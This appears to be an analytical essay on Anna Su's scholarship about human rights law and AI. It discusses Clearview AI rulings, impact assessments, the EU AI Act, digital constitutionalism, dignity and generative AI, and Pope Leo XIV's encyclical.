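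She answers that courts can read human rights structurally, paying attention to imbalances of power and leaving room for the state to protect collective interests. The European Court of Human Rights has already required governments to change institutions in cases about the right to life and the ban on torture. Her counterexample for AI is Clearview AI, an American company that copies pictures of faces from public websites and converts each face into a numerical identifier. It sells searches of the resulting database, mainly to police and other government agencies. Canadian regulators found that this amounted to mass surveillance.

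Su dates their finding to December 2021, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) shows that the federal privacy commissioner and the authorities of three provinces published it on 2 February that year. In December, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec turned the recommendations into orders, which the federal office announced in *Clearview AI ordered to comply with recommendations to stop collecting, sharing images* (2021). The lawyer Jasmine Samra explains that the federal commissioner has no power to make such orders.

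Clearview challenged all three orders. In British Columbia it argued that the province's privacy law could not apply to a company that had left the Canadian market in July 2020. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*. Justice Iyer (2026) reasoned that Clearview was still closely enough connected to the province because it had kept collecting the faces of people there. She also upheld the finding that photographs on social media are not "publicly available" under the statute, so the company needed consent. Clearview had said it could not comply, although it had agreed in an Illinois lawsuit to stop acquiring facial data from that state's residents. In April it asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal, and both sides had filed their arguments by early June, according to the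 docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

The other provinces have given Su less support. In Alberta, a judge held in 2025 that the province's consent rules were too strict about material that people had posted publicly, and so infringed freedom of expression. Clearview had used that right to weaken a law that protects another human right, privacy. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* mentions a Quebec ruling on confidentiality but none on the merits. Clearview is still contesting a £7.5 million fine that Britain's privacy regulator imposed in 2022. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports a three-day hearing in October 2026 on how far British law reaches a foreign company that serves foreign police forces.

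The Clearview case answers the structural critique better than *Bridges* would. Regulators began the investigation themselves, looked at the company's whole business and made orders that protect everyone in a province, including people who do not know that Clearview has their picture. Two things weaken the example. The authorities applied Canadian privacy statutes, so the case is better evidence of what domestic law with similar aims can do than of what international human rights law can do. And Clearview's database grew from about three billion images at the time of the finding to 30 billion by 2023. Moyn's own point also stands, because no privacy ruling affects the distribution of wealth. Changing that distribution calls for taxation, competition law and labour law, which Su does not claim human rights can replace.

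### From impact assessment to company defence

Cooptation is the capture of human rights language and procedures by the actors they were meant to restrain. Su starts from the legal scholar Ari Waldman's view that AI systems are products of a style of management that prizes efficiency above other values. She argues that in such a setting human rights can become one more thing to measure. Her example is the Global Reporting Initiative, a framework for company reports that draws on UN conventions. Its critics say it has encouraged box-ticking and created an industry of outside experts who certify the results.

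The usual instrument for AI is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a product or operation affects people's rights. Su describes the danger in general terms, so the example here is invented. A city plans to use software to select welfare claimants for fraud investigations. Claimants object that it treats poor people as suspects and that the city should not use it at all. The city hires a consultant, who needs questions that can be answered and so checks whether error rates are similar across ethnic groups and whether an official reviews every flag. The software passes, and managers take this as proof that it respects human rights, although nobody has addressed the claimants' objection. A year later the software wrongly flags a woman and the city stops her payments. When she complains, the city's lawyers present the assessment as evidence that the city took proper care. Su calls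 such a record a "justificatory digital trail".

Her first real example is an audit of the Bisha mine, which she places in Ethiopia. It is in Eritrea, as the audit's title in her footnote shows. Nevsun Resources, the Canadian company behind the mine, had a human rights policy that incorporated the UN Guiding Principles. In 2015 an external auditor called the risk of child labour there "remote". By then, Eritrean workers were suing the company over alleged forced labour and torture. Canada's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2020.

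Su uses the contrast to suggest that an assessment can be lip service, but it doesn't prove that. Child labour and the torture of adult workers are different abuses, so the auditor may have been right about child labour even if adults were tortured. The court did not decide whether the workers' allegations were true, and the parties settled before trial. The favourable audit also did not protect the company from being sued.

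The second example is Facebook's assessment of its operations in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017. Su writes that UN investigators had found that Facebook played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred. The head of the UN mission used that phrase about social media in March 2018, and the mission's report that September called the role of social media "significant". Facebook hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to do the assessment, and Su writes that it "predictably" concluded that the company had not caused or contributed to any harm. This makes the report sound more favorable to Facebook than it was. When Facebook published it in November 2018, the company conceded that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

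Su reports a better criticism from the researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, who found that the assessment did not adequately examine Facebook's most serious effects on human rights in Myanmar. They still favour such assessments but want them to cover technical as well as social factors. On a platform where software selects the posts people see, studying only hateful users would miss part of the cause. This assessment also came after the expulsions, so it could at most help prevent a repetition.

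Whether an assessment restrains anyone seems to depend on who examines it afterwards. In *Bridges*, the police assumed in their data protection assessment that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The judges found this assumption wrong and held the assessment deficient, which helped the claimant. In *Thompson and Carlo*, the judges treated the policy's compulsory proportionality assessment as "a real and effective safeguard" but did not check how well officers carried it out. Page notes that the police are supposed to compile a new watchlist for each deployment. The court accepted that they might have used the same one in two places but treated this as outside the case. Counting the existence of a procedure in the police's favour without testing its quality is close to what Su feared.

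Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes a version of the procedure compulsory. Certain organizations must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the Council and the European Parliament both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems.

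Unlike a voluntary scheme, Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes the assessment a legal duty and requires the organization to send the results to a regulator. But the organization still assesses itself, usually with a standard questionnaire, and can start using the system without the regulator's approval of its answers. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most private employers that screen job applicants. Public authorities must publish a summary of their findings, except in policing, migration and border control, where outside scrutiny would be especially valuable. Unless regulators challenge poor assessments, Article 27 could produce the same paperwork as a voluntary scheme.

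AI has become harder to assess since Su wrote. She discussed single-purpose systems and thought general AI was far off, but general-purpose models now do expert work in many fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. An assessor could at least list the people the Arkansas algorithm would affect, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses in advance. It therefore makes sense that the AI Act puts the duty to assess on the organization that uses a system, but a hospital or a welfare office may know little about how the model works.

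Su's last objection is that debates about assessments skip the question of whether anyone should build some of these systems at all. An assessor whose client has already bought the software is unlikely to raise it. Legislators can, and the EU has done so for a few uses. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database.

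## Digital constitutionalism, gender equality and human dignity in her later work

Su began to look beyond existing human rights law before her article on it was published. Her curriculum vitae lists two talks at the Schwartz Reisman Institute titled "A Constitution for the Metaverse?", an online seminar in March 2022 and a keynote lecture that June (Su, 2023). The term "metaverse" described shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. Su wanted to know what should limit the private companies that write the terms on which people speak, trade and meet online, a question that applies beyond virtual worlds.

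### A constitution for the metaverse

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on the keynote, *Anna Su explores digital constitutionalism and the futures of digital governance*, bases the case for regulation on platforms' incentives. Platforms profit from sales and from the time people spend on them, and they use data collection and machine learning to increase both. A more profitable platform is not necessarily better for the people who depend on it, and Su considers regulation increasingly necessary.

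Su recommended digital constitutionalism, which applies constitutional ideas, such as rights and limits on power, to digital technology and the companies that run it. Scholars disagree about its exact definition. According to *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* (Yilma, 2025), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor coined the term in a 2010 doctoral thesis about limits on private power. The term became prominent after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013, as campaigners, governments and some companies proposed bills of rights for the internet.

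A company that runs a virtual world might close the account of a woman who earns her living by teaching there, without explanation, as its terms of service allow. A government that closed a school would normally have to point to a published rule, give reasons and let the owner appeal to someone independent. A digital constitutionalist would expect much the same of the company.

Su argued that a digital charter of rights would work best as an international framework, not as a national constitution adapted to the internet. She thought it should apply existing human rights online, as the UN Human Rights Council had urged in a 2016 resolution. She thought it should also recognize new rights specific to digital settings, because a claim has more legitimacy when its vocabulary fits the situation. She also wanted the charter to work outside the courts, as a code of conduct that spreads values such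 as equality, democracy and the rule of law.

The new rights go further than the 2022 article, but a right written for virtual worlds would start without the decades of case law that she valued in existing rights, and it could be as vague as the ethics codes she criticized. She acknowledged that digital rights are hard to enforce, especially across borders, and that the harm an AI system does may become apparent only later. National charters can also fail to become law. The institute's report mentions Canada's Bill C-27 as a promising example, but the bill, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, never passed.

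Terzis (2024), in *Against digital constitutionalism*, objects that the approach ignores how companies make digital technology. Digital constitutionalists treat the users of a platform as if they were citizens. Citizens can, at least in principle, change the constitution they live under, whereas users get a contract they can only accept or refuse. Users' data is also a raw material of the business, so Terzis thinks the theory mistakes objects for subjects. The people who design the hardware and software make the important choices before anyone discusses rights. The public may debate how a company moderates content, but not whether social media should depend on advertising. A digital constitution might therefore get the teacher her appeal, but it would give her no say over whether the headset tracks her eye movements or what the company does with the recordings.

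Terzis also rejects the idea that technology companies became powerful because there was no law to stop them. The European Commission approved Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick, and the EU's data protection regulation accepts direct marketing as a possible ground for processing personal data. If law helped to create this power, adding a constitutional layer could make that power look more legitimate without reducing it.

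Yilma, a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, replies that critics have looked at only part of the movement, which is best understood as a discourse in which states, campaigners and companies put forward declarations of rights to persuade one another. Some declarations have had an effect, since UN resolutions on privacy in the digital age took up themes that the bills of rights had promoted, such as encryption. This is a fair answer to the charge that digital constitutionalism is a cover for corporate interests. But it defends the project by claiming less for it, because a discourse cannot bind Meta, and it does not address Terzis's point about product design.

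Su's version of digital constitutionalism is a little less exposed to Terzis's criticism than some others. She studied the subject partly because she thought regulators need to understand how an internet built on ideals of openness became a set of "walled gardens". She planned a longer treatment with Giovanni De Gregorio, one of the scholars Terzis criticizes most. Her 2023 curriculum vitae lists their review article, "Digital Constitutionalism", as forthcoming in 2024. It does not seem to have appeared, and it is not among the selected publications on her University of Toronto faculty page, *Anna Su*, which include work from 2025 and 2026.

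Lawyers traditionally understand constitutional law as a limit on the state. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI faculty fellows advance interdisciplinary research on the social impacts of AI*, Su said the wider aim of this work was to determine how the power of technology companies should change that understanding, and whether the understanding of human rights should change too.

### From data protection to ownership

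In her July 2023 review of *Beyond Data* by Elizabeth Renieris, Su questioned calls for new rights more closely than she had before. Renieris argues that lawmakers have spent fifty years protecting data and have largely forgotten to protect people. European countries passed early data protection laws in the 1970s and 1980s in response to government databases. Current rules still rely on notice and consent, which work badly when people do not know who is collecting their data or drawing inferences from it. Renieris also thinks that a narrow idea of privacy benefits large companies. If privacy means only that data stays confidential, a company can strengthen its position by keeping everyone's data inside its own systems and still claim to protect privacy.

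Renieris proposes returning to the full range of rights in the Universal Declaration, reviving neglected ones such as freedom of thought, and possibly adding new ones. Su found the diagnosis convincing but the proposal "light on details". Since she took it for granted that the UN covenants cover AI, she wanted to know what they require in particular settings. She cited Philip Alston's UN report on digital technology in welfare states as an example of useful work. She also mentioned proposals such as Wendy Wong's right to data literacy and Nita Farahany's right to cognitive liberty. Su did not reject new rights, but she insisted on "a clear articulation of what rights exist and how they apply".

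Lawyers can interpret an old right more broadly or create a new one, and both are difficult. *How far can you go?* (2025) examines attempts to fit internet access, digital self-determination and algorithmic fairness into existing human rights treaties, and whether such broad readings are legitimate. A government that ratified a covenant in the 1970s can object that it never agreed to guarantee internet access. A new right avoids that objection if governments negotiate and ratify a new text, but this can take a long time, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows.

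Su had a larger doubt about how much rights can change a business model. Privacy became a "ubiquitous mantra" in the same years that the surveillance economy grew. She therefore ended the review with questions for future research: who should own and control these companies and technologies, how they should be governed, and whether a reading of human rights less focused on individual autonomy could address inequities built into the digital economy. The review concedes more to the structural critique than the 2022 article did, and it anticipates part of Terzis's objection by about a year. She left the question of ownership open, and the work that followed is mostly about what people stand to lose.

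### Rebecca Cook and the reinterpretation of rights

In *Gender Equality, AI and the Future of Human Rights*, Su (2025) wrote about Rebecca Cook, a Toronto law professor known for her work on women's rights and reproductive health. In the abstract, Su credits Cook with a founding role in bringing gender into international human rights law, and concludes that human rights can be "reimagined" for new technologies. Su is particularly concerned with biased algorithms and gender-based violence that technology makes easier. The AI convention and the UN's non-binding 2024 Global Digital Compact both include principles of gender equality. The difficulty is that human rights law is mainly about states, while private companies dominate the technology.

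The law on violence against women is a good test of Su's optimism, because it has already overcome a version of this difficulty. The 1979 UN women's convention has no article on such violence, and many governments treated a beating at home as a private matter. In 1992 the committee that monitors the convention declared that gender-based violence is a form of discrimination, and that a state may be responsible for private acts if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent or punish them.

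The European Court of Human Rights extended similar reasoning to the internet in *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), again without a new treaty. Someone had published a woman's intimate photographs and created fake profiles in her name, and she blamed a former partner. The court held that Russia had violated her right to private life by failing to protect her and failing to investigate properly.

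If this is the kind of change Su has in mind, it adds something important to her 2022 article, where she relied mostly on meanings that courts had already settled. It shows that a state's duty can extend to private conduct that a treaty's drafters never mentioned. But this protection still depends on the state. The Council of Europe expelled Russia over the invasion of Ukraine six months after the *Volodina* judgment. A remedy that begins with the police investigating one man is also poorly suited to software that can produce a fake intimate picture of anyone in seconds.

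### A right to reality

In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company's chatbot, could now edit images and video. Users soon had it undress people in photographs. Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, responded that "the right not to be generated is the next frontier of human dignity". Madung thinks designers can build systems that respect bodily autonomy in digital space, as societies have learned to respect it in physical space.

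Su had been working on generative AI and dignity since at least 2023. That work led to *A Right to Reality* (Su 2025), an article for the *Nordic Journal of Human Rights*. (The Social Science Research Council dates it to 2025, but her faculty page lists it as forthcoming in 2026.) In the abstract, she argues that, at least so far, the risks of generative AI "cannot be fully articulated within any existing vocabulary". She proposes to examine them through human dignity, the equal worth of every person and the stated basis of rights in human rights law. She intends this "dignitarian lens" to identify the human interests at stake, and so to help people express the basic concerns behind a world in which humans and machines can coexist. She calls identifying these interests "itself a worldmaking activity", perhaps because people who agree on what they need to protect have already begun to decide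 what sort of world they want. The abstract does not list the interests or define the right in the title.

Starting from interests can reveal losses that a list of rights misses. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a dead man's messages, and his daughter talks to it every evening for years. A lawyer who starts from the list of rights will probably find little wrong, because the daughter agreed to the service, the dead have few privacy rights, and nobody has censored her or discriminated against her. Someone who starts from dignity can first ask what she might be losing, such as the chance to mourn or the habit of talking to people who can disagree with her. This describes the loss, but whether the law should protect any of those things is a separate question.

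Existing vocabulary describes many of the best-known harms quite well, though. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) assesses generative AI against familiar standards, including privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. A woman whom Grok digitally undressed can call this a violation of her privacy, and probably discrimination too. Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes* (2026) draws on the right of publicity, which protects people against certain uses of their name or likeness. That right emerged over a century ago, when another new technology made it possible to capture people's likenesses and spread them widely. Goodyear would use it to make platforms remove improper deepfakes in order to prevent harm to dignity, which suggests that protecting dignity does not always require a new right.

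Su's claim is more convincing when a harm has no particular victim. A realistic video of a riot that never happened may not copy anyone's face or defame anyone, but after enough such videos, people may stop believing real ones. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information, but it also protects much false speech, and it is unclear who could sue whom over such videos.

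In *The Right to Reality*, Frazier (2023) had already proposed a right with nearly the same name for this problem. Frazier worries that AI-generated content could make the marketplace of ideas fail, and the right is meant to protect space for democratic deliberation. Su starts from the worth of the person, so her approach could also cover losses that have nothing to do with politics, such as the daughter's.

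But dignity may be too vague to guide rules on AI. In *Digital Dignity*, Kadioglu Kumtepe and Riley (2024) call it a "shibboleth", an idea with great moral force but no clear content, although they also consider it the basis for the demand for humane systems. The EU's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it.

Courts have had mixed results with dignity. In 2006 it gave Germany's Constitutional Court a clear reason to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held, among other things, that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save other people. Dignity was less helpful in a French dispute over dwarf-tossing, a nightclub entertainment, because both sides appealed to it. A town banned the practice, and the highest administrative court upheld the ban in 1995 in the name of dignity. The performer,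 Manuel Wackenheim, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that the ban had put him out of work and that dignity consisted in having a job. He lost in 2002.

The daughter could end up in Wackenheim's position. A regulator might say that the chatbot exploits her grief, and she might answer that respecting her dignity means letting her decide, so appealing to dignity does not settle the argument. Su's approach can partly survive this objection, because the abstract presents dignity as a way to find interests, which requires less precision than a legal rule. Someone would still have to turn those interests into definite duties, and Su had found that kind of detail missing in Renieris.

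Sue Anne Teo, a human rights scholar, has a more fundamental doubt. In *Human dignity and AI*, Teo (2023) distinguished AI's effects on particular rights from "second-order challenges" that those rights cannot effectively address, and explored how useful dignity could be. She is more pessimistic in *Artificial intelligence and its slow violence to human rights*. Human rights law is meant to empower individuals against far more powerful actors, but Teo argues that people are increasingly unable to understand the harm AI does to them or hold anyone accountable for it. AI also undermines the assumptions behind rights such as privacy and freedom of thought. She thinks even a broad interpretation of dignity cannot meet the challenges, because some of them concern dignity itself.

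Teo and Su agree that the existing list of rights is inadequate. They seem to differ on whether human dignity, the foundation of those rights, can support more of them. If living with machines that imitate people changes what people think a human being is, lawyers cannot simply appeal to dignity as a fixed standard.

### Pope Leo's encyclical and the loss of judgement

One of Su's 2016 articles traces Catholic constitutional thought up to *Dignitatis Humanae*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration that based religious freedom on human dignity. She returned to the subject of religion in July 2026 with *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI* (Su, 2026), an essay on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published that May. Leo makes dignity the fundamental criterion for judging technology. He warns against reducing people to output or data, and asks the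 world to "disarm AI", by which he means giving up the pursuit of geopolitical or commercial domination.

Su compares the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* with *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended labour unions and living wages in 1891. She places the earlier letter toward the end of the first Industrial Revolution, whereas *Magnifica Humanitas* has come near the start of the AI age. She thinks the new encyclical gives legitimacy to criticism of biased models, exploitative data practices and concentrated economic power, because the church "answers to neither shareholders nor states". This legitimacy will count for less with people outside the church, unlike the local acceptance she credited to human rights.

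Her main criticism is that Leo could have reflected more deeply on what it means to be human. The encyclical contrasts the proud builders of the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah, who led the people of Jerusalem in rebuilding their city together. Su thinks this contrast assumes that human nature stays constant and that people only have to choose well, whereas she thinks AI could change the people who are choosing. She draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that people form virtues through repeated action, which implies that they can lose them through disuse. People become patient or prudent by having to be, and they get less practice when AI makes decisions for them, changes how they grieve or shapes their emotional lives.

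She adds the prophet Isaiah's story of a man who burns some of his wood for fuel, carves an idol from the rest and cannot see that this is absurd. The encyclical gives people tools for evaluating AI, but whether they will keep the faculties they need to use those tools is "a prior question".

Su's 2022 argument about human rights law also depends on people being able to recognize a wrong and object to it. In the Arkansas case, Louella Jones could tell that her care was inadequate, and a judge could see that the official notice was misleading. If people lost that ability, better definitions and stronger courts would not help much.

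It is unclear how likely this is. Su offers a philosophical argument and cites no study showing that AI has weakened anyone's judgement. Disuse also does not always matter, since most people have stopped memorizing telephone numbers without becoming less prudent. An AI system that challenged its users' reasoning might even make them exercise their judgement more. But researchers could test part of the worry, for example by comparing how well welfare officials spot wrong decisions after a year with or without a recommendation system. If the officials who had used the system did worse, the human oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would protect claimants less than legislators expect.
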